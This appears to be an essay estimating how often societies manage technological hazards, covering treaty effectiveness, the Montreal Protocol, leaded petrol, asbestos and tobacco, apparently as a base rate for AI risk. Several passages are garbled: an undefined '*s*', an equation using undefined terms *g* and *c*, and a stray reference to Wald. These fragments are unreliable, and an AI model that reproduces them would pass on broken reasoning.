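*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral et al., 2022) found that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments meant them to do. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and some may have done harm. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was linked to more child labour.

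To combine studies of such different things, they converted each result to a *z*-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty estimated to have cut pollution by 10 tonnes, with a standard error of 5, has a *z* of 2, and so does one estimated to have cut it by 0.1 tonnes, with a standard error of 0.05. The method can therefore show whether the evidence points towards an effect, but it gives little information about the effect's size.

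The title of Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, is also stronger than the evidence. In the summary, they wrote that many treaties outside trade and finance had either not worked or had too little rigorous research behind them to show that they had. A treaty that nobody has studied properly could still be a complete success.

The team chose its main comparisons in advance. Its published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, included comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of countries involved, so the researchers didn't pick out trade and finance after seeing which treaties had done well.

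Enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature that seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance work better. Rules on transparency, oversight and complaints made no clear difference. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, only two of the five environmental treaties had enforcement, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did. The finding therefore rests on two treaties, a weak basis for advice. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement. He also said treaties among a handful of countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories.

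It is hard to separate a treaty's effects from what its members would have done anyway. Some governments sign because they already intend to comply, which makes a treaty look effective. Others sign to look respectable and then carry on as before, which makes it look useless or harmful. Hoffman's team suspects that this second pattern occurs with human rights treaties. One study found that governments were less likely to torture a year after signing the Convention Against Torture, while another found that signing made torture more likely. The team also found larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification, and none after a treaty came into force. Hoffman takes this as a sign that negotiations change how governments behave, but the same pattern would appear if governments sign when they are about to change anyway.

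Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal, but political scientists had already debated this selection problem. In 2005, Jana von Stein questioned whether treaties change what governments do or mainly attract governments that would have complied anyway. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* replied that treaties can do both, and it reported a substantial effect after matching similar countries. That dispute was about commitments to the International Monetary Fund, so the result fits the exception that Hoffman and colleagues made for finance.

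Even a flawless version of the treaty study would not give *s*. The study includes human rights treaties, which have little to do with dangerous technology, and leaves out dangers on which governments never reached an agreement. A treaty's effect is also easiest to measure when some countries stay out and can serve as a comparison. The treaties that optimists about AI like to cite are harder to evaluate, because almost every country joined them or because they are meant to prevent something rare, such as a nuclear war. The analysis covers only five environmental treaties, so the overall result is weak evidence about any particular one, including the ozone treaty.

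## The Montreal Protocol and why ozone was an easier case

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Optimists cite it as proof that governments can avert a global danger. Critics reply that ozone was an unusually easy problem, so success with it is a poor guide to harder ones. Their reply depends on whether ozone was easy from the start. It was if cheap substitutes and a cooperative industry already existed when scientists gave the warning. But if those appeared because governments were about to act, nobody could have counted on them beforehand.

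### From the warning to the treaty

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his team developed in 1928 as coolants for refrigerators. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, air conditioners, insulating foam and solvents for cleaning circuit boards.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where CFCs end up. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react again. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Because CFCs last for decades, ozone loss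 would continue long after factories stopped making them.

The American government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any ozone loss, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but not to any cuts. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". A NASA satellite had recorded it too, but the processing software had flagged such low readings as probable errors.

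On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Protocol in Montreal. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers. Poorer countries got ten extra years. Members also agreed to stop buying the chemicals from countries that had not joined. In later steps, they would stop selling the chemicals to those countries and stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

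The 1987 cuts were too small to stop chlorine from rising in the stratosphere. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries help poorer ones pay for the phase-out. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years. In Copenhagen in 1992, the rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996, while poorer countries had until 2010. Members can also vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, without each parliament having to ratify a new text.

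The Montreal Protocol is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), a notice from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

### The gain from acting alone

Countries that share a problem often face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain if all of them acted but does even better by leaving the work to others. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, drew on the economist Scott Barrett to argue that the United States did not face this dilemma over ozone, because it would have gained from the Montreal cuts even if no other country had made them.

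In a prisoner's dilemma, a country's own emissions cuts cost it more than it gains from them alone, but less than it gains if every country makes cuts. For ozone, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, or about $3.6 trillion if every country made cuts. Cutting was therefore worthwhile for the United States whatever other countries did. Sunstein reports that some of the most influential analyses of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, implied that the treaty would cost the United States more than the country gained, even if everybody complied.

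Most of the estimated gain came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them among people not yet born. Sunstein notes that officials used a relatively low discount rate, meaning that they reduced the value of later benefits only slightly. A higher rate would have lowered the estimate. But even a tenth of the estimated gain would have given the United States about $140 billion in benefits for its $21 billion in costs.

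Many other countries had less to gain, and Barrett's game theory helps explain why they joined. Suppose a country that stays out loses trade worth *t*, and one that joins receives *f* from the fund. Joining is then worthwhile if *g* + *t* + *f* is larger than *c*. As more countries join, *t* grows because outsiders have fewer places to sell their refrigerators, which gives the remaining countries more reason to join. The trade measures also made it harder for CFC factories to move to countries outside the treaty. Negotiators designed both the trade measures and the fund, so neither was a natural advantage of the ozone problem.

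National interest doesn't explain everything, though. Britain was much slower than the United States to accept limits on ozone-depleting chemicals but has been keener on limiting greenhouse gases. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) takes this contrast from Sunstein's account. Some people in Washington also didn't see the gain at the time. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred to have Americans wear hats and sunglasses. He disputed the reports, but part of the administration resisted strong controls only months before the signing.

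Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully apply to climate change, and that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. If Magraw is right, ozone was easier mainly because so little of the economy had to change. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) similarly argued that dealing with global warming means restructuring societies built on carbon, but added that climate negotiators could still learn from Montreal.

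Sunstein also notes that many countries cut their emissions without waiting for others, so some of the fall might have happened without the treaty. That matters little for a base rate, which includes dangers managed by any means.

### DuPont and the substitutes

No more than about two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so negotiators had few producers to win over. This advantage already existed in 1974, so it isn't a product of hindsight. But thousands of businesses used CFCs in their products and had reason to fear the cost of replacing them.

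CFCs had few producers, which for more than a decade mostly helped the industry organise against regulation. In 1975 DuPont bought full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the theory that CFCs deplete ozone and promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they threatened health. The company looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1980, producers and users founded a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist further controls.

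The industry changed its position in September 1986, when the Alliance accepted a limit on the growth of production and DuPont backed an international agreement. American firms expected to face controls at home and preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors. DuPont could be flexible because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales, and it hoped to sell the replacements. This fits Maxwell's view that the company acted in its economic interest.

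Even then, DuPont did not agree to stop making CFCs. In early March 1988, half a year after the signing, its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in production. Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Within days, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The company took nearly fourteen years to change its position, and most of the change came after governments had begun to act.

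Before the treaty, chemists knew of compounds that could replace CFCs in refrigerators, but these cost several times as much, and nobody would buy them while CFCs stayed cheap and legal. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have substitutes on the market in about five years if regulation created the demand, which the treaty then did. Electronics firms, which had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, found ways to solder that needed no cleaning, and some of them saved money.

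Sunstein gives American companies much of the credit for this innovation, and they deserve some. But in 1986 the best evidence indicated that replacing CFCs would be expensive, and people learned otherwise only by regulating them. Substitutes were feasible, but without regulation nobody had a reason to pursue them. Their feasibility was still an advantage, because for some dangers no chemist or engineer can name even an expensive alternative.

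### Damage that people could see

The ozone hole gave people a striking picture of the danger, but the timing only partly supports critics' frequent claim that this made agreement easy. When governments signed the Protocol, scientists had not settled what caused the hole. Some blamed CFCs, and others suspected unusual winds or the solar cycle. NASA was flying research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile during the weeks the delegates met, and two weeks after the signing the team announced its evidence that chlorine was to blame. Benedick, the American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had not been a basis for the talks.

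The predictions the negotiators used had become less alarming. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. It lowered that estimate to between 5% and 9% in 1982, and to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Opponents of regulation could fairly say that the predicted damage had shrunk with each new estimate. Governments still signed the treaty in 1987, which makes it a better example of acting under uncertainty than its critics acknowledge.

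The ozone hole probably did more to strengthen the treaty than to start it. By 1990, when members agreed in London to end CFC production, scientists had confirmed the cause of the hole and found ozone losses above cities in the northern hemisphere.

Luck also played a part, since industry had not chosen chlorine over bromine to protect the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, the world would have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it.

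### CFC-11 and other leaks

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was declining in the atmosphere more slowly than expected, at about half its pre-2012 rate. The simplest explanation was new production, although the protocol's members had reported almost none for years. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the extra emissions to eastern China. A UN-backed scientific panel later found that these emissions, mainly from factories in northeastern China, had declined significantly since 2018 (Axios' *UN report* (2023)).

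This episode can support either side. A breach of the treaty went on for years while official reports showed compliance. Then scientists detected it from measurements of the air, and emissions fell. The scientists could find the factories because monitoring stations happened to be downwind, and they never located the source of much of the remaining increase. Large parts of the world, especially in the global South, still have few stations, so other breaches may have gone unnoticed because nobody was in a position to measure them. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members discussed adding stations but couldn't agree on how to run them, as the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade.

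A legal gap may do more lasting damage than the illegal factories. The treaty's limits don't cover feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape and that its production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, found much higher emissions. They project that 3.6% will escape between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changes, and that this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration.

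The treaty also moved some of the harm elsewhere, because many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment, which commits countries to cut their use by 80% by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that almost all members met their first targets and that world production peaked in 2023. But atmospheric measurements of one of these gases, HFC-23, suggest higher emissions than countries report.

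Funding has also fallen. Members gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), the fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that it would need at least $1.23 billion for the new period. The Ozone Secretariat considers $695 million adequate. Since campaigners have an interest in a high estimate and officials in a reassuring one, the next three years will be a better test of whether the money is enough.

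### Recovery so far

The ozone hole opens every southern spring, and its size depends on the weather as well as on chlorine. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and at its worst the missing ozone weighed over a quarter less than the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. It estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level. Citing only one of these years could make the recovery look almost complete or badly off course.

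The level of ozone-depleting chemicals is a steadier measure. Since about 2000 it has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was in the Antarctic stratosphere before the hole appeared. In 2022 the scientific assessment that WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Estimates for the Antarctic have since moved later, and The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s. The executive summary of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

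### The grade

Ozone depletion counts as "prevented" because people acted on the warning and the main harm, large-scale ozone loss, never came. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

Ozone deserves a higher grade than "controlled late" because the harm so far is small beside the harm averted, whereas leaded petrol and tobacco did most of their damage before governments controlled them. The lower grade would still be reasonable. Thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and the hole that formed in the meantime will keep returning for decades. The extra ultraviolet light has probably caused some skin cancers that stronger action in the 1970s would have avoided. "Held so far" fits less well. Members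 could still break the rules, as the CFC-11 case shows, but the old gases decay on their own, so the danger shrinks each year that members comply.

A reference class made only of cases like ozone would overstate how often people manage hard technological risks. Suppose that 5 of 25 such risks have few producers, substitutes within reach and a powerful country that gains by acting alone. If people manage four of those five but only five of the other 20, the rate is 80% for the ozone-like risks and 36% for the whole class. The 80% rate would be the right starting point for a new danger known to share those features. It would be misleading for a danger that lacks them, or for one so new that nobody can yet tell whether it has them.

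Looking only at successes like the Montreal Protocol would make a weak first agreement seem less dangerous than it is. The 1987 cuts would not have stopped the loss of ozone, but the layer thinned slowly enough for members to meet again in 1990 and 1992 and correct their mistake. If the danger had grown faster, the same treaty might be remembered as a failure.

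## Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco: hazards controlled late

Thomas Midgley, the chemist whose team developed CFCs, also put lead into petrol. Governments did little about leaded petrol, asbestos or tobacco until the products had been harming people for decades.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted more powerful engines to compete with Ford, but these engines "knocked" because the fuel ignited too early. In 1921 Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Ethanol did too, but was likely to be much less profitable, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In 1924 General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the lead additive. They kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and sales literature to avoid alarming the public.

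The first serious warning came in 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

In October 1924 a worker at Standard Oil's plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and he died within days. Four colleagues died the same week, and 35 others had severe symptoms of lead poisoning. At least six more people died at the two other sites where companies handled the lead additive. General Motors had paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, on terms that let the Ethyl Corporation approve drafts. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau published a report that found no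 danger to the public. Public health experts objected that the tests had used too few animals for too short a time.

The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General held a one-day conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the delegates that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the petrol before the public and the government noticed. A government committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers. In 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban but urged further study because longer use might do harm, and sales resumed.

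The government left most of the further study to the industry. Robert Kehoe was the Ethyl Corporation's medical director from 1925 to 1958 and ran a laboratory that the lead and car industries funded. *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of lead poisoning policy, describes American lead research as dominated by the industry, particularly by Kehoe. He argued that lead occurred naturally in the human body and was harmless below a certain level. Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

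The geochemist Clair Patterson was measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth when he found that lead from the air and from people kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had mistaken the usual amount of lead in people's bodies for the natural amount. Kehoe had no unexposed people to compare with, because by then everyone had absorbed lead.

In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman reported that schoolchildren with the most lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, though none had obvious symptoms. In 1991 two psychologists who had worked on the industry's side of lead disputes accused him of scientific misconduct, but the inquiries that followed found none. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, wrote that it took two years to put lead into petrol and sixty to get it out.

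Health evidence was only one reason the United States limited lead in petrol. In the 1970s car makers began fitting catalytic converters to clean exhaust fumes, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could have justified its limits on that ground alone, but it feared that engineers would invent converters without platinum. It therefore also justified the limits on health grounds, and the industry challenged them in court and lost, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. *Lead in petrol* (1990) records that American surveys from 1976 onwards showed lead in people's blood falling closely in step with lead in petrol.

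In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign to end leaded petrol, more than 100 countries, most of them poorer ones, still used it. Algeria was the last to stop selling it for road vehicles, in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel in 2026, and a lot of lead remains in soil.

### Estimates of the harm from lead

Doctors can't tell whether lead caused one person's low IQ score or heart attack, so researchers compare groups of people with different blood lead levels.

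In 2022 Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. They took children's blood lead from national surveys where these existed. For earlier years they inferred it from how much leaded petrol drivers had burned, so the result depends on reconstructed exposures for older people. They then converted blood lead to IQ points lost, using the rate found in studies of children. The estimate includes lead from paint and pipes as well as petrol. An average loss of 2.6 points would be too small to notice in any one person, which fits Henderson's prediction.

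Bruce Lanphear and colleagues measured blood lead once in about 14,000 American adults and followed them for some 19 years. Those with more lead died of heart disease more often. In 2018 the team estimated that very low blood lead in everyone would prevent about 256,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease in the United States. People with more lead in their blood are also more likely to smoke and be poor, and although the researchers adjusted for this, such adjustments are never perfect. Their estimate also covers lead from every source, not only petrol.

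UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reported that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion each year. These figures match a 2011 study by two researchers in California, which scaled up results from national studies to the whole world and gave a range of about $1 trillion to $6 trillion. The figures compare a world without leaded petrol to one in which every country still used it. Most of the benefit therefore began long before Algeria became the last country to stop, although UNEP's announcement could be read as saying that this final step would save all those lives.

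### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat, which made them popular for insulation, brakes and roofing. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that officials ignored reports like hers, though nobody refuted them.

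In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about an asbestos worker he had treated. The man had told him that ten people were working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. His count included the dead as well as the survivors, whereas Wald had no damage records for the bombers that did not return. Nobody on the inquiry checked the count, and asbestos stayed off the list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because of the health risk.

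The British government commissioned a full study in 1928. Its investigators examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them and in two-thirds of those employed for twenty years or more. These figures were probably too low because the investigators examined only people still working in the factories and so missed those who had become too ill to continue, another example of survivorship bias.

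The study led in 1931 to the world's first rules on asbestos dust. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years. In 1938 the chairman of Turner & Newall, a large British producer, told shareholders that its directors had learned of the danger only in "comparatively recent years", according to *Thirty Years on the Asbestos Frontline* by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat (IBAS), a campaign group.

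In 1953 Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. He found that those exposed to asbestos for at least twenty years had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. In 1960, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found earlier exposure in all but two of 47 cases. Some patients had never worked with asbestos but had played on waste dumps as children.

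Industry obstruction explains only part of the delay. Mesothelioma takes about forty years to appear, and lung cancer from asbestos takes twenty to twenty-five. Whenever factories reduced their dust, they could claim the new conditions were safe, and nobody could test the claim for decades. Smoking also causes lung cancer, which made the effect of asbestos harder to see.

The long delay also makes deaths harder to estimate. In 1999 the epidemiologist Julian Peto projected about 250,000 mesothelioma cases in the European Union over the next 35 years. Including lung cancer and asbestosis, Gee and Greenberg give a total of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths. Projections like Peto's start from the death rates of people born in each period and assume how those rates will change with age. The British version assumed that men born after 1953 would face half the risk of those born in the mid-1940s, which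 nobody could yet confirm. The World Health Organization (WHO) now attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos at work. Researchers can count mesotheliomas fairly directly, since asbestos causes most of them, but they have to estimate how many lung cancers it causes.

### Asbestos in 2026

Britain decided to ban white asbestos (chrysotile) in 1998, a century after Deane's report, and the European Union followed a year later. More than 50 countries had banned asbestos by 2024, according to ASSP's *EPA Bans Ongoing Uses of Asbestos*. But Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil still mine it, and builders in Asia use it in roofing sheets and cement pipes. Brazil has outlawed its use at home but continues to mine it under a disputed exemption, according to IBAS's *History before It Happens* (2026).

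The amount of asbestos still used worldwide is uncertain. Flanagan (2026), in *Asbestos*, a data sheet from the US Geological Survey (USGS), estimated that the world used 930,000 tons in 2025, down from about 2 million in 2000. USGS (2025) had given 1.1 to 1.4 million tons a year for the previous decade, so the new estimate looked like a sharp fall. But Kazan-Allen (2026), in *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain*, quotes an informed source who called the fall "a bit of a mirage", because the first Russian figures had been too low and newer ones showed normal production. The source is anonymous, but the data sheet's figure for Russian output, about 310,000 tonnes, is less than half the average of about 715,000 tonnes a year in the five years before 2024. It seems safer to assume that world use has barely changed in ten years.

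Controlling a hazard can take a long time even after its use has collapsed, as asbestos in the United States shows. In 1989 the EPA issued a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court struck down most of the rule in 1991 because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" option. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains that Congress removed that requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still in use in the country. By then, American consumption had fallen from 803,000 tons in 1973 to little more than 100 tons.

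Industry groups sued because they thought the EPA's asbestos ban went too far, and unions and health organisations sued because they thought it did not go far enough. In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, told the court that it would reconsider the ban, which it expected to take about 30 months. A year later its lawyers defended the ban at a hearing. On 19 November 2026 the same appeals court that had struck down the 1989 rule dismissed every challenge. Engelhardt (2026) wrote for the judges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that none of the groups had shown that the rule injured it or its members in a way that entitled it to sue.

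The EPA's asbestos ban is the first under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the US chemicals law, to survive an appeal (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). But the court dismissed the challenges for lack of standing, without considering whether the EPA had acted lawfully. Another panel of the same court had recently annulled a similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, because the agency had exceeded its powers (the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* describes both decisions). The ban also takes effect in stages. Some chlorine plants have until 2036 to replace their asbestos parts, and one nuclear waste site may use asbestos gaskets through 2037. The ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

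### Tobacco and manufactured doubt

German researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1939, but the study that changed medical opinion came in 1950, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients in London hospitals with similar patients who had other illnesses. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, against 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar findings in the United States that year. In 1954 the American Cancer Society reported that the death rate was 52% higher among smokers than among non-smokers.

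Cigarette companies responded with what historians now call manufactured doubt, which means making a scientific question still look open after the evidence has largely settled it. They paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. They also supported organisations that called for more studies, which made scientists seem divided. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes a tobacco executive who wrote that "Doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind.

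The tactic works because a company only needs people to put off a decision, which is easier than convincing them that a product is safe. Each call for another study sounds reasonable, and sales continue while researchers carry it out. The makers of leaded petrol had used some of the same methods, funding friendly research and treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, while Turner Brothers tried to hide a finding.

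Manufactured doubt can also mislead people who grade risks. In 1955, a careful observer reading newspapers that reported both sides might have graded tobacco "danger disputed". Companies can keep a real danger in that grade for years, so an analyst who uses it should check who is funding the dispute. Funding alone doesn't prove that a doubt is false, but the findings of Doll and Patterson, who had no stake in the products they studied, held up better than Kehoe's.

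The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and American cigarette packs carried a warning from 1966. Tobacco companies had lobbied for a single mild line and fought stronger wording, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. In 1998 the four largest companies settled lawsuits by American states and agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

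In 2003 WHO's member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which commits its parties to measures such as advertising bans, smoke-free public places and large health warnings. It has more than 180 parties, but the United States has signed and not ratified it. WHO estimates that one adult in five used tobacco in 2024, down from one in three in 2000. Because the population has grown, the number of users has fallen much less, to about 1.2 billion.

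WHO says tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year, of whom about 1.6 million are non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke. Estimates of this kind use the attributable fraction, the share of deaths that would not have happened without the exposure. If a share *p* of people smoke and smoking multiplies the risk of dying from a disease by *R*, the fraction is:

attributable fraction = *p*(*R* − 1) / (*p*(*R* − 1) + 1)

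Suppose that a quarter of people smoke and that smoking triples the risk of dying from a disease. The fraction is then 0.5 / 1.5, or a third, so smoking would account for 300 of every 900 deaths from that disease. The method assumes that smoking causes the whole difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers, which is much safer to assume for lung cancer than for diseases that also depend on income and diet.

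### Measuring the delays

The table counts the years from the first serious warning to an early control and to a later landmark.

| Hazard | First serious warning | Early control | Later landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1973, first American limits on health grounds (51 years) | 2021, end of sales for road vehicles (99 years) |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931, British dust rules (33 years) | 1998, British decision to ban chrysotile (100 years) |
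| Tobacco | 1950 | 1966, American pack warnings (16 years) | 2003, framework convention (53 years) |

The early controls were often weak, so the shorter delays make the record look better than it was. The British dust rules were largely unenforced, and the first cigarette warning was a single line. The starting dates are also debatable. Deane warned about lung damage, not cancer, and counting from Doll's 1955 paper would cut the delay before the British asbestos ban from 100 years to 43. Counting from the German research would add 11 years to both tobacco figures.

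Of the three hazards, only leaded petrol has reached the end of the delay between warning and worldwide control. Asbestos still has no worldwide ban 128 years after Deane's report. An average delay calculated only from hazards already controlled would leave out the slowest cases.

### Three rules for grading a late success

Suppose a government bans a product after it has killed a million people, and the deaths then stop. Whether that counts as successful management depends on which of three rules the grader uses.

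Under the first rule, final outcome, a hazard counts as a success if people have it under control now. Leaded petrol counts because no country still sells it for cars. A ban after a century counts as much as a ban after two years.

The second rule, harm before control, is based on how much damage people suffered between the warning and effective action. Leaded petrol clearly fails this rule, because American drivers burned it for about half a century after Clark's letter, and by the mid-1970s the United States and Europe were each releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year.

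The third rule is harm avoided compared with no action. Leaded petrol passes again if UNEP's estimate of 1.2 million deaths a year is even roughly right. But this rule needs a guess about how long the danger would have lasted if nobody had acted. If a product does the same harm every year, would have stayed in use for *T* years after the warning, and comes under control after *D* years, then:

share of harm avoided = (*T* − *D*) / *T*

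Action taken after 50 years avoids half the harm if the product would otherwise have lasted 100 years, but only a sixth if it would have lasted 60. Leaded petrol might have declined anyway as catalytic converters spread, so without action it could have lasted for much less time than UNEP's comparison implies.

In 2014 Theodore Holford and colleagues applied the third rule to tobacco. They reconstructed Americans' smoking habits by year of birth and modelled what would have happened if the habits from before the 1964 report had continued. They estimated that smoking caused 17.7 million early deaths between 1964 and 2012 and that tobacco control prevented another 8 million, or about 31% of the early deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

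| Hazard | Final outcome | Harm before control | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Asbestos | Passes in countries with bans, fails worldwide | Fails | Passes where bans hold, though deaths fall decades later |
| Tobacco | Fails, though smoking is declining | Fails | Passes in part |

All three hazards fail the second rule, which is the relevant one for a new danger that might leave no second chance. The grade "controlled late" reflects both this failure and the eventual control. It fits leaded petrol well but is generous for asbestos and tobacco, because some countries have greatly reduced both dangers while millions of people elsewhere remain exposed. A stricter grader could call these two "not controlled", so a base rate should be calculated both ways.

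### Why optimists rarely cite them

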